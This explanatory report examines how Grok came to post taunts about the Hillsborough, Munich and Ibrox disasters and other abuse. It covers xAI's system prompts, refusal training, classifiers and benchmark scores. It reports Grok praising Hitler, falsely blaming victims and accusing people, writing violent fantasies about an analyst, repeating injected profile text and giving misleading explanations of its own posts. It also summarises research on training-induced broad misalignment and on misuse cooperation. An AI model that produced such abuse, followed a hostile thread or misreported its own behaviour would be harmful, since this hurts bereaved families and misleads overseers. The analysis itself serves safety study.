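The developer in this example cares about safety. If graders put the harm of instructions for a weapon at 5, the same weight of 1 gives complying a score of −4, and the model learns to refuse. A single weight can therefore lead the model to refuse dangerous requests but comply with cruel ones. The refusal policy that Fernández described to MPs, with its threshold of serious harm, works in roughly this way.

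The figure of 0.6 is also a judgement that depends on how graders see the request. If they mistake a taunt for ordinary football banter and rate its harm at 0.3, the model complies until the weight reaches about 2.33, twice the earlier threshold. Tragedy abuse is easy to misjudge this way because it may contain no slur and often targets a club's supporters, a group that few policies list as protected.

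Research on harmful output has a similar gap. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews 372 studies of language models and harmful content, selected from 3,347 records dated between January 2022 and May 2025. Most of the studies deal with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easy to label and test for, while harassment has had less attention. Several of the definitions of harassment in the review, including one it attributes to X, are based on characteristics such as race, disability or illness. A grader who applied such a definition strictly would find little wrong with an insult to the Hillsborough families. The review covers only published research, however, and companies may train on categories they do not publish.

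Even a weight above the threshold doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the model draws its answers at random. Suppose training sets the odds of complying rather than refusing at *e* to the power of *d*/0.1, a common form for such models, where *d* is the score for complying minus the score for refusing. With a weight of 1.5, complying scores 0.1 and refusing 0.3, so the odds are *e*⁻², and the model still complies about 12 per cent of the time. If twenty users each try once, the chance that at least one of them gets the taunt is about 92 per cent. On X, unlike in a private chat, the other users can all read that taunt and copy the request.

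Harris reports that Sky News saw requests for "vulgar" comments in March 2026 that Grok did not answer, and suggests that xAI may have programmed Grok not to respond to certain terms. That is plausible. A model that declines a request normally writes a refusal, so silence points to software outside the model or to a limit on how many replies Grok posts.

### What a requested tone brings with it

A chatbot can be vulgar without abusing anyone. Around Grok's launch in 2023, an X employee shared an example in which someone had asked it for a vulgar answer about when to start playing Christmas music, and the answer was crude but had no victim. Whether a requested tone leads to abuse depends partly on what else changes inside the model when the tone changes. Since 2025, researchers have been able to measure some of these changes.

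In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues gave two small open models pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be evil or to be kind. They asked each model the same questions under both instructions and recorded its internal activity. The average difference between the two sets of recordings gave them a direction in that activity, which they called a persona vector. Adding the vector to a model's activity made the model show the trait more strongly. Under a range of other system prompts, the model's position along the vector just before it wrote the first word of an answer predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations between about 0.75 and 0.83. Much of an answer's character is therefore already set when the model has finished processing the instructions and the request.

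*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) extends this to 275 roles, played by three open models. It found that the roles differed mainly in how far each was from the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. Pushing a model away from the assistant made it more likely to take on other identities. Keeping its activity within the assistant's normal range roughly halved harmful answers to requests that exploit role-play. Refusal training mostly teaches the assistant to refuse, so a request that moves the model towards a foul-mouthed football fan also moves it away from the character trained to refuse. None of these experiments used Grok, which is much larger than the models Chen's team studied but is trained in the same two stages.

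Asking for humour can also change which groups a model depicts. In *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (2025), Saumure, De Freitas and Puntoni had ChatGPT create pictures of people and then asked it to make each picture funnier. They examined 600 images from 150 prompts. The funnier versions showed more people who were old, heavy or visually impaired, and fewer women and members of racial minorities. One likely explanation is that OpenAI had trained its systems to avoid jokes about race and gender, so the humour relied more on groups that the training protected less.

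The study covers only pictures from one company's system, so its findings may not apply to written insults. Still, football supporters and accident victims resemble the groups that appeared more often in the pictures, since hardly anyone writes safety rules for them. The pattern fits Grok only in part, because its users also got abuse about Islam and Hinduism, which any ordinary hate speech policy would cover.

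A developer can also train a model to use a particular tone, which can have unintended side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to answer more warmly. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models on factual and medical questions, and were about 40 per cent more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Models trained to be cold stayed about as accurate as before, so the added errors came from warmth rather than from any change of tone. This is probably because people who write warmly tend to avoid contradicting one another.

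By that reasoning, a blunt chatbot should be good at correcting users, and xAI promotes Grok as blunt. But being blunt in X posts often means insulting somebody, and users who request a roast are asking for the insult without the correction.

Training a model on a narrow task can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant provides code with security holes, without mentioning them. None of the examples concerned politics or people. The trained model gave malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time to a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, and some of these answers expressed admiration for Nazi leaders. The original GPT-4o gave no malicious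 answers to these questions. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 per cent.

In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code because they were teaching a class on security. The model trained on these examples did not become malicious, even though the code was the same. In the main experiment, the model seems to have learned less a coding habit than a character, that of an assistant that would give insecure code to a user who hadn't asked for it. This suggests a risk for any company that trains a chatbot to be edgy. If many of the training examples are contemptuous, the model may become contemptuous in general. Nobody has shown that this happened to Grok, and xAI gave a different explanation for Grok's worst public episode.

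### The system prompt and the thread: Grok in July 2025

On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that his staff had significantly improved Grok. xAI then added lines to Grok's public system prompt, on Sunday 6 July according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) and on Monday 7 July according to Fortune (2025). xAI's additions included instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated.

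On Tuesday 8 July Grok praised Hitler, repeated stereotypes about Jewish surnames and called itself MechaHitler, after a video game character. The worst exchanges began after floods in Texas killed children at a Christian summer camp and a troll account with a Jewish surname posted a callous remark about them. In a widely viewed thread, Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot from a video owned an X account with that surname, and accused her of celebrating the children's deaths. NPR found what appears to be the same video, posted on TikTok in 2021, four years before the floods, and the woman appeared to have no connection to the X account.

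Users contributed a good deal to Grok's abuse. One asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", a question that invites the answer Grok gave. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting.

On Friday 11 July xAI apologised and said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally added outdated instructions to the text that Grok received. They stayed live for 16 hours. xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part at a time and see what changes. The engineers traced the behaviour to three lines, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduces on his blog. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context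 and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply like a human, be engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

Two of these three lines would be harmless in a bakery's chatbot, but they did harm here because of what else was in the thread. According to xAI, the instruction to follow a post's tone made Grok prioritise matching earlier posts, even unsavoury ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. It also made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already brought out, including hate speech. In terms of the formula, the system prompt increased the influence of the thread. Each hateful reply then became part of the thread for the next one, so the effect could grow with each reply.

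This account is probably right in outline, since the timing fits and only xAI could run the tests, but it leaves some questions open. The line about politically incorrect claims was also in force on 8 July, and xAI removed it that day. Willison points out that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of the system prompts xAI had published, so nobody outside the company could have noticed it beforehand or can repeat the ablations now. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model, but the two are hard to separate. An instruction to match the tone of a thread can produce praise of Hitler only if the model is likely enough to generate such praise when given that instruction, and that depends on training.

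Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That describes the other abuse from those days, which users deliberately asked for. Grok answered prompts about Will Stancil, a political analyst in Minnesota, with graphic fantasies of sexual violence and instructions for getting into his home, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota political analyst Will Stancil faces disturbing threats from X chatbot Grok* (2025). A gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker weeks earlier. Because Stancil is an individual, his case doesn't depend on whether a rule on hate speech covers a group.

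### The requests of March 2026 compared

Users who made requests about football asked for the same tone but differed in what else they supplied. The table shows what the press reported about four of these requests.

| Target | What the user supplied | What Grok added |
|---|---|---|
| Liverpool supporters | The names of Hillsborough and Heysel, and a demand to be vulgar and not hold back | The false claim that supporters caused the Hillsborough disaster |
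| Diogo Jota | His name, a demand for a vulgar roast, and the false accusation that he killed his brother | A roast that repeated the accusation as fact |
| Manchester United supporters | The club's supporters as a target, and a demand to try hard to offend them | The Munich air disaster |
| Rangers | The club as a target, and a demand to be vulgar and not hold back | The Ibrox disaster, and blame for the club |

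The user chose the subject by naming Hillsborough and Heysel, but Reason's description of the request contains no claim about who was to blame. Grok seems to have added that itself. The pairing of the two disasters may have helped, because text that mentions both is more likely than most to talk about the supporters' guilt. By writing "don't hold back", the user also in effect asked the model to leave out the caveats and corrections that a cautious answer would contain, including the most important one about Hillsborough, that the supporters were not to blame.

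The requests about Manchester United and Rangers appear not to have named a tragedy, so Grok supplied one. Yardbarker's *Grok posts 'vulgar' comments about Munich air disaster* reports that on the Saturday a user asked for a post about United's fans, told Grok to "really try and offend them", and got a response about the crash. The request about Rangers, as Harris describes it, did not mention Ibrox either. If these accounts give the full requests, Grok turned a general wish to offend into tragedy abuse. The training text makes the crash a likely subject for a post meant to offend United fans as much as possible, because rival supporters have sung about Munich for decades to hurt them. A check that looked only for the names of disasters in the request would have found nothing.

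The reports may not give the full threads, and they do not quite agree. Yardbarker also says that users had been asking for vulgar remarks about the Munich disaster itself. Sports Illustrated's *‘Sickening, Irresponsible’—Man Utd, Liverpool Defeat Elon Musk in AI Battle* describes requests meant to offend both clubs' fans by referring to tragedies, which could mean that the users named them. A user could also have mentioned Munich in an earlier post that Grok received as part of the thread. X removed posts that would help settle this, so it remains uncertain how much Grok contributed to the Munich and Ibrox posts. The evidence of Grok's contribution is firmer for Hillsborough, because the reported request names the disasters but does not mention blame.

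X could resolve some of the uncertainty. Fernández told MPs on 9 March that X's engineering teams were investigating the problem to make sure it didn't happen again, Carroll reported. In his April letter to Parliament, he listed xAI's safeguards but did not say what caused the March posts. In July 2025, xAI had at least published the lines it blamed.

### False premises

Calling Jota a "brother killer" is an example of a false premise, an untrue claim built into a request. The user put the accusation into his description of the man to be roasted, rather than asking whether Jota had killed his brother or stating that he had. Grok could either accept the description and write the roast, or dispute it and fail to do what the user had asked, and training that rewards compliance favours writing the roast.

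A model can accept such a premise even when it has the facts to reject it. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this with medicines in *When helpfulness backfires*. They chose drugs that have both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, and confirmed that the models could match the two. Then they told each model that the drug under one of the names had new side effects and asked it to write a note advising people to take the other instead. Three GPT models complied with all 50 requests, even though both names in each request referred to the same drug.

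The models had the relevant knowledge and wrote the misleading notes anyway. When the researchers told them that they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 94 per cent of the requests. Newer models may do better without this help. The result still matters for Hillsborough, because being able to describe the inquests correctly in one answer would not stop Grok from contradicting them in another.

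It is unclear whether Grok had an instruction of this kind in March 2026. elifuzz, a web page that archives system prompts, has an unverified copy of a Grok prompt dated 17 February, less than three weeks before the posts. It tells Grok to politely decline requests to present incorrect information, and not to support slurs or tropes about any group. It also tells Grok that it has no restrictions on "adult sexual content or offensive content". The copy seems to come from Grok's chat service, and the reply bot on X may have had different instructions.

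If the reply bot did have these instructions, they would have permitted a vulgar roast of Jota but forbidden the claim that he killed his brother. The model would have had to separate the two within a single short request, and the instructions didn't explain how. This is harder in a roast, where exaggeration is normal and a false accusation can pass for more of it.

### Text from users' profiles

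Five months later, on Tuesday 11 August 2026, Grok posted messages that falsely accused Musk of a serious crime against children and called for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that users had apparently supplied the entire accusation themselves, by manipulating Grok into repeating text from their profiles. IBTimes UK's follow-up, *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026), reports that Grok itself attributed the posts to a prompt-injection glitch.

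Prompt injection means that a model treats text from a source other than the request, such as a profile or a web page, as an instruction. The label fits this case only loosely. If users asked Grok to repeat what their profiles contained, the instruction was in the request, and the profiles held only the words to be repeated. Either way, Grok composed little or nothing. It published the words under its own name without checking what they accused anyone of. The Manchester United request was nearly the opposite, because the user seems to have supplied only a target and Grok the subject and the wording.

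Musk was well placed to answer the accusation because he controls both the chatbot and the platform. If strangers had accused a private person this way, that person would have had to notice the post, report it and wait for the platform to act.

InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on the American site Futurism, adds that when users asked Grok to explain the messages, it called the accusation a system error with no evidence behind it. The accusation did lack evidence, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause. The model generates that explanation as it does any other answer, by producing a likely continuation of the thread, and in this thread people are demanding an explanation. In July 2025 Grok explained its use of the name MechaHitler as satire, and on the evening of 8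 July it attributed its posts to "an earlier model iteration". Three days later xAI, which had run the tests, blamed the instructions.

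## What safeguards exist and what each can and cannot catch

Any of several safeguards could have stopped Grok's posts about Hillsborough or Munich. Before anyone tags the chatbot, its developer has written rules for users, trained the model to refuse some requests and given it a system prompt. When a request arrives, a classifier can check it before the model answers, another can check the answer, and a word filter can search either text for listed terms. People can also review replies, although on X they seldom see one before the public does.

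### The written rules

A chatbot company's acceptable use policy lists what users must not do with the chatbot. The policy has no effect until the company trains the model on it, builds filters to match it or suspends the accounts of people who break it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers. All ten published their bans, but only three disclosed how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

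xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which took effect in January 2025, urged users to "be a good human". It barred them from defaming people, violating their privacy or doxing them (publishing their private details). It had no rule on harassment, mockery or the victims of disasters. xAI's *Terms of Service* are broader and prohibit "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities", but do not define abuse.

xAI now trades as SpaceXAI, and the current policy bears yet another name. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August 2026, is much longer than the version of January 2025. It bans abusive activity in general and, among many other things, depicting a person "in a defamatory manner or portraying them in a false light". False light is a term from American privacy law for a misleading and highly offensive portrayal. The policy still has no rule that mentions harassment, mockery,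 the dead or the bereaved.

The request for a roast of Diogo Jota would probably break the new rule on false light, if "a person" includes a dead man. The user who made the Hillsborough request seems to have broken no rule except the general ban on abuse, because the false blame apparently came from Grok and the policy binds users rather than the chatbot.

By the end of 2025, some competitors had rules that came closer to covering abuse about tragedies. Anthropic barred users from humiliating individuals or celebrating their suffering. OpenAI's rules covered harassment and defamation. Google's covered harassment, bullying and insulting others, which left moderators to decide whether "others" included people who died in 1958. Meta's bullying standard, which applies to posts on Facebook and Instagram, mentioned mockery of a person's death but protected public figures less than private people.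 All four companies revise their rules often, so the wording may have changed.

X told MPs in its April letter that its rules for posts also apply to Grok. Its abuse policy has prohibited denying that a mass-casualty event happened, for instance by calling survivors actors. But someone who blames Liverpool supporters for Hillsborough does not deny that 97 people died there, so a moderator who applied this rule literally would leave the post up. In February 2024, X withdrew a separate policy on misinformation in crises, according to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*. That policy dealt with unfolding emergencies and is unlikely to have covered a disaster from 1989.

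### Refusal training and the system prompt

After refusal training, the model's response depends on all of its input, including the system prompt and the thread, but the model has no rule to look up.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published a month after the football posts, describes the company's method. Its engineers first train the model on sample answers that include reasoning about the refusal policy. They then give it a mixture of harmful and harmless requests and reward it for treating each correctly, which sharpens the boundary between them. Grok should refuse when a request shows "a clear intent to violate the law", but it should not over-refuse "sensitive or controversial queries".

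A request for a vulgar joke about the Munich air disaster will rarely meet that test. Mocking the dead is generally lawful in the United States, where xAI is based, and a user who asks for banter appears to want amusement, not to commit a crime. By xAI's standard, the request is closer to the controversial queries that Grok should answer. The model can therefore write tragedy abuse even when its refusal training works as intended. Safety researchers spend much of their effort on jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a model's training, but the users in March 2026 asked plainly and seem not to have needed one.

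For certain subjects, xAI also uses a newer method that rewards the model for giving a helpful answer within safe limits, instead of teaching it only to comply or refuse. This could work well for requests for banter, because a model trained this way might joke about Manchester United's defending and leave out the people who died in the crash. xAI does not name the subjects it uses the method for.

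The operator can also put refusal instructions in the system prompt. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports tests of the model with the refusal policy included there. One sentence forbidding jokes about people killed in real disasters would cover Hillsborough, Munich and Ibrox. However, the model would still have to recognise that a taunt refers to a disaster, and a long hostile thread could override the instruction, as threads overrode the model's training in July 2025.

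Making a model more obedient to its system prompt helps only if the prompt is good. In automated audits, xAI pressed Grok to assist with misuse during tasks that used software tools. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 18 per cent of these scenarios, and in 32 per cent when a system prompt encouraged the misuse. The earlier Grok 4 had cooperated in 16 per cent with or without such a prompt. xAI attributes the change to Grok 4.20 being better at following instructions.

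Outsiders can read some of these instructions because SpaceXAI publishes a collection of prompts for its chat assistant and its reply bot on X. After the July 2025 episode, Willison pointed out that staff updated the collection by hand and urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically. As long as staff update it by hand, readers cannot use the collection to establish which instructions the reply bot had on a particular weekend.

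### What xAI tests

xAI's main refusal test consists of several thousand requests in six languages. A separate model reads each answer and judges whether Grok assisted or refused. The card for Grok 4.20 gives a violation rate of 0.00, which rises to 0.01 or 0.02, depending on how the company runs the model, when the requests include a user's jailbreak.

These results are little evidence about tragedy abuse, because a model could pass the whole test and still insult the Hillsborough families whenever someone asked. xAI reused the test from Grok 4, and xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) says it measures willingness to help with "serious crimes", starting with child sexual abuse material. Each item is also a single request with no earlier conversation, whereas the reply bot often answers in the middle of a quarrel.

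xAI's account of Grok 4.20's safety tests uses the word "harassment" once, as an example of the tasks in AgentHarm, a public test that gives models openly malicious tasks. Grok carried out 30 per cent of them. xAI gives no separate figure for harassment, and the tasks are designed for an agent with tools. Committing fraud, for example, is quite different from writing a cruel joke. xAI also let outside evaluators test an early version, focusing on catastrophic risks.

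By August the company was testing more subjects. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives separate results for child safety, weapons, self-harm and jailbreaks, but none for harassment or abuse of real people. It reports that Grok 4.6 wrongly complied 0.93 per cent of the time in a general test covering "the major policy categories", but does not break the figure down. The company's stated standard was now to refuse when there was a clear intent to cause severe harm or commit a crime. The company had not yet brought this model to X when the card appeared.

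One test in that card resembles the Jota case but does not cover it. The test measures sycophancy, the habit of giving up a correct answer to agree with a user, by giving the model a question together with misleading information. Grok 4.6 gave in 0.04 per cent of the time. The user who wanted a roast of Jota asked no question, so Grok had no correct answer to give up.

The company's honesty test would probably miss the case as well, because its graders do not count a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role and not asserting a real belief. The rule is sensible for fiction, but it also covers a model playing a comedian at a roast. That model could falsely accuse a dead man of killing his brother without lowering its honesty score.

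In September, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced a new model and described its safeguards as "entirely new". The safety figures in the announcement cover cybersecurity and biology. In one cybersecurity test, for example, only 3.3 per cent of risky requests got through. The new safeguards may also cover abuse of real people, and the company may run tests it does not publish.

The emphasis on weapons and crime is deliberate. xAI explained in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that it had concentrated on malicious use and on loss of control over AI systems. Testing for bioweapons should come before testing for jokes, but a test for tragedy abuse would take little work by comparison. A few hundred requests and a grader with a list of disasters would be enough to find out whether Grok still does what it did in March.

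### Filters on the request, the answer and single words

A request classifier checks the user's message before the model writes anything. It can block a dangerous request using little compute, even if a jailbreak would have worked on the model itself. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which came out less than four months before the football posts, lists such filters for bioweapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The Grok 4.6 card adds cybersecurity and notes that the filters run on "some deployment surfaces", so it is unclear whether the reply bot on X has them all. Neither card lists a filter for harassment.

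Such a filter would have had trouble with some of the March requests anyway. A classifier that received only the request about Manchester United supporters, for example, would have had to predict that Grok would bring up the Munich crash. An operator could block every request to offend a club's supporters, but this would also block much harmless teasing about results.

A classifier that checks the answer does not have to predict what the chatbot will say, because it receives the text that is about to appear. This check suits reply bots well. Private chat apps often display an answer while the model is still writing it, but a reply on X appears all at once, so the operator can hold it until the check is complete. The delay would be short. Wang and Li (2025) report that OpenGuardrails, a free classifier for companies that run chatbots, takes less than about 275 milliseconds in 95 per cent of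 cases.

An answer classifier misses abuse that does not look like abuse. Zhang and colleagues cite a distinction between explicit toxic content, such as swear words, and implicit toxic content, which relies on sarcasm, euphemism or knowledge of the world. The taunt "always the victims" is implicit. It contains no slur, attacks no protected group and does not mention a disaster. To catch it, a classifier has to connect the phrase with Liverpool and then with Hillsborough. To recognise that the blame in Grok's Hillsborough post is false, it would also need some information about the 2016 verdicts.

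A large language model can usually supply those facts when asked. Classifiers tend to be smaller because they run on every message, and they learn from examples labelled by people or other models. If a labeller who has never followed English football marks "always the victims" as harmless, the classifier learns to do the same. Giving the classifier better general knowledge does not fix this. Someone has to define tragedy abuse as a category and collect examples of it, ideally with help from people who have heard the chants.

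Word filters are the simplest of these tools. They compare a text with a list of banned words and block it if any match. They catch every listed slur that is spelled as listed, and a company can set one up in an hour, so they are useful as an emergency fix. But they take no account of context. A filter that blocked "Hillsborough" would stop a taunt, but also a pupil's question about the inquests and messages about the Sheffield district or the Florida county of the same name. Without that word on its list, the filter would let through the taunt "always the victims".

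### How a classifier reaches a decision

Wang and Li built their classifier from an ordinary language model with 14 billion adjustable numbers. They trained it further until it answered "safe" or "unsafe" when it received a message, and then compressed it so that it would run faster. The program does not simply accept the word the model picks. It takes the model's raw scores for the two words, *z*<sub>safe</sub> and *z*<sub>unsafe</sub>, and turns them into a probability:

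p(unsafe) = *e*^*z*<sub>unsafe</sub> ÷ (*e*^*z*<sub>safe</sub> + *e*^*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>)

Suppose a taunt without any slur gets a raw score of 1.8 for "safe" and 1.2 for "unsafe". These scores convert to a probability of about 0.35 that the taunt is unsafe. The program blocks a message when this probability reaches a threshold set by the operator. With the same scores, the program lets the taunt through at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.3.

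Wang and Li let operators change the threshold for each request and choose which categories to block, such as sexual, political and violent content and leaks of private data. A joke about a stadium crush fits none of these neatly, though an operator might hope the violent category would catch it.

To score a classifier, researchers run it on texts that people have already labelled. Recall is the share of the abusive texts that it flags. Precision is the share of the flagged texts that really are abusive. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall and dreadful precision, so researchers often combine the two measures in a single number, the F1 score:

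F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both parts are high. Wang and Li compared several systems on four sets of English answers. Average F1 scores ranged from 56.8 to 88.5 out of 100, and their own system scored highest. Its lead over the next best system shrinks from 8 points to about 2 without one set, on which it scored 95.4 and no other system exceeded 70.5. It may be far better at that kind of text, but Wang and Li were testing their own system, so the result is less reliable than an independent test would be.

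F1 also depends on who labelled the test data. Qwen3Guard, a classifier from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a strict setting that counts controversial texts as unsafe and a loose one that counts them as safe. On one set of requests, its largest version scored 91.4 with the strict setting and 76.0 with the loose one. On another set, the same version scored higher with the loose setting, at 82.8 compared with 68.9. The people who labelled the second set evidently tolerated more, and labellers disagree about texts like tragedy abuse without slurs.

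### Why rare abuse is expensive to stop

A good score on a test set can also mislead because such sets usually contain a much higher proportion of abuse than real traffic does. Suppose a reply bot writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 1,000 are abusive, and a classifier checks them all. The classifier catches 95 per cent of the abusive replies (its recall) and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

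The classifier stops 950 of the abusive replies and misses 50. It also blocks 1 per cent of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990 replies. Its precision is

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 0.087

so fewer than one in eleven of the blocked replies is abusive. The F1 score is about 16 out of 100. On a test set in which half the texts are abusive, the same classifier would have a precision of 99 per cent and an F1 score of 97.

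The operator can raise the threshold to block fewer harmless replies, but then more abuse gets through. The table adds two higher thresholds to the example, again with invented rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Abusive replies missed | Harmless replies blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 500 | 100 | 83% |

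Which threshold is best depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let one published piece of abuse be as bad as *k* needless blocks. If a reply has a probability *p* of being abusive, publishing it has an expected cost of *pk* and blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The operator should block it when

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5. In the table, the medium threshold is better than the high one once *k* exceeds about 3, and the low threshold is best once *k* exceeds about 60.

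For a reply bot, a figure above 60 is easy to defend, because a user whose harmless joke disappears loses a few seconds, while a taunt about the Hillsborough disaster may reach thousands of people, some of whom were there. In a private chat, the abuse reaches only the person who asked for it, at least at first, so a higher threshold makes more sense. An operator that uses one setting for both will either annoy its private users or expose strangers on the platform to abuse.

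The false alarms from a low threshold are not spread evenly across subjects, and the totals do not show this. A classifier that has learned to associate disasters with abuse will make most of its mistakes on messages about disasters. Suppose 5,000 of the harmless replies concern real tragedies. If half of the 9,990 false alarms fell on these, the filter would block nearly all of them. A bereaved relative who asked about the second inquests would get no answer, and neither would a journalist checking the death toll.

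Wang and Li's system accepts a new threshold with every request, so an operator could solve part of this problem by setting a low threshold when a user asks for an insult, a roast or something vulgar, and a higher one for ordinary questions. The requests of March 2026 would have been easy to sort because the users said openly what they wanted. The operator would still need a classifier that could recognise tragedy abuse in the reply.

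High overall recall can hide a complete failure to catch tragedy abuse. If 50 of the 1,000 abusive replies in the example were tragedy abuse, the classifier could miss all 50, catch everything else and still have a recall of 95 per cent. A company that wants to know how well its filter protects the Hillsborough families has to measure recall on tragedy abuse separately.

Measuring recall in live traffic is laborious because someone has to find the abuse that the filter missed. In the example, 50 of the roughly 989,000 published replies are abusive. Reviewers who sampled published replies at random would read nearly 20,000, on average, for each abusive one they found.

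Platforms often give lawmakers figures that are easier to measure than recall, the share of all violations that a safeguard catches. A TikTok executive, Alistair Law, told MPs on 24 March 2026 that the company had removed 99.3 per cent of "violative content" in the third quarter of 2025 before any user reported it (transcript, Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). This figure is not recall, because TikTok can count only the violations it knows about. It would leave out a cruel video that neither TikTok's software nor its users flagged.

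### Human review

A human reviewer can read the thread, look up the disaster and tell a historian's question from a taunt, but this takes time. In the example, the low threshold flags 10,940 replies in every million. If an operator had these reviewed instead of blocking them, the work would take about 182 hours at one minute per reply. At the medium threshold it would take 30 hours, but the reviewers would never see the 200 abusive replies that the classifier had passed. Reviewers also need to know the subject, because someone who has never heard of Ibrox may approve a reply that any Rangers supporter would recognise as abuse.

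X relies on its users to correct some posts. Volunteers in its community notes system propose notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if contributors who have disagreed in the past rate it helpful. Fernández told the same committee that the system had 1.25 million contributors, more than 76,000 of them in Britain. Asked why X did not remove misinformation itself, he answered, "We are not the arbiters." A note could correct the claim that Liverpool supporters caused the Hillsborough disaster, but not a joke that makes no factual claim, and the post stays up in either case.

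Users can also report a reply. xAI said in its 2025 framework that third-party reports are of limited use for AI systems but may work better on social media, where platforms rely on them to discover new forms of abuse. Other people can see and report Grok's replies on X, but a relative of someone who died at Hillsborough has to read the reply before reporting it.

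## What tests show about how readily models abuse real people

xAI publishes no separate figure for harassment, so evidence on how readily Grok and its competitors abuse people has to come from outside the companies. Most university researchers who study this use refusal benchmarks, which are fixed collections of harmful requests. They send the same requests to several models and count how many each model declines.

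### What a refusal rate measures

*AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a typical example. It contains 5,694 requests covering 314 risks named in government regulations and company policies. Language models drafted the requests, and people revised them to make each harmful aim clear. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers, giving 1 point for a refusal, 0.5 for an evasive answer, and 0 for help with the harmful task, even if the answer included a warning.

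To check the grader, the researchers compared its marks with those of people, using a statistic called kappa. It corrects the observed agreement *a* for the agreement *c* that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86, which is high. Two graders would reach that value if they agreed on 93 per cent of answers and chance alone would give 50 per cent. The result shows that GPT-4o could recognise a refusal, which is easier than recognising a taunt about Hillsborough.

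The scale suits requests for weapons better than requests for banter. If a user asks for a post to offend Manchester United supporters, a flat refusal would score 1 and a joke about the club's defending at most 0.5, although the joke may well be the better answer.

A refusal rate also counts every failure equally, whether it is a crude joke about a manager or a false accusation against the Hillsborough dead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on such pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled justification for the levels.

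Nor does a refusal rate show how often abuse will occur in use, because that also depends on how often people ask for it. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of requests that are harmful

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95.1 per cent of requests for hateful or toxic content. In a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, such requests made up 0.14 per cent of all requests. If Claude 3 Haiku received them at the same rate, it would be expected to produce about 7 abusive replies per 100,000 requests (0.049 × 0.0014). On X, a trend can change the share of abusive requests overnight. If they made up 5 per cent of requests to a reply bot, the same model would produce about 245 abusive replies per 100,000 requests.

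### Scores for insults and mockery

Of all the categories in these benchmarks, "Celebrating Suffering" is the closest to abuse about real tragedies. It comes from the list of risks in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which Zeng and colleagues' benchmark is based on. The category includes belittling victims or violent events, denying well-documented atrocities and whitewashing acts of war. Of the 13 sets of company policies in that study, 12 had a rule of this kind.

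Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates the benchmark with new requests in four languages and applies it to 14 models. The table gives the average scores of six of them, where 1 means the model refused every request.

| Model | Harassment | Celebrating suffering | Offensive language | Defamation | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
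| Grok 4.3 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
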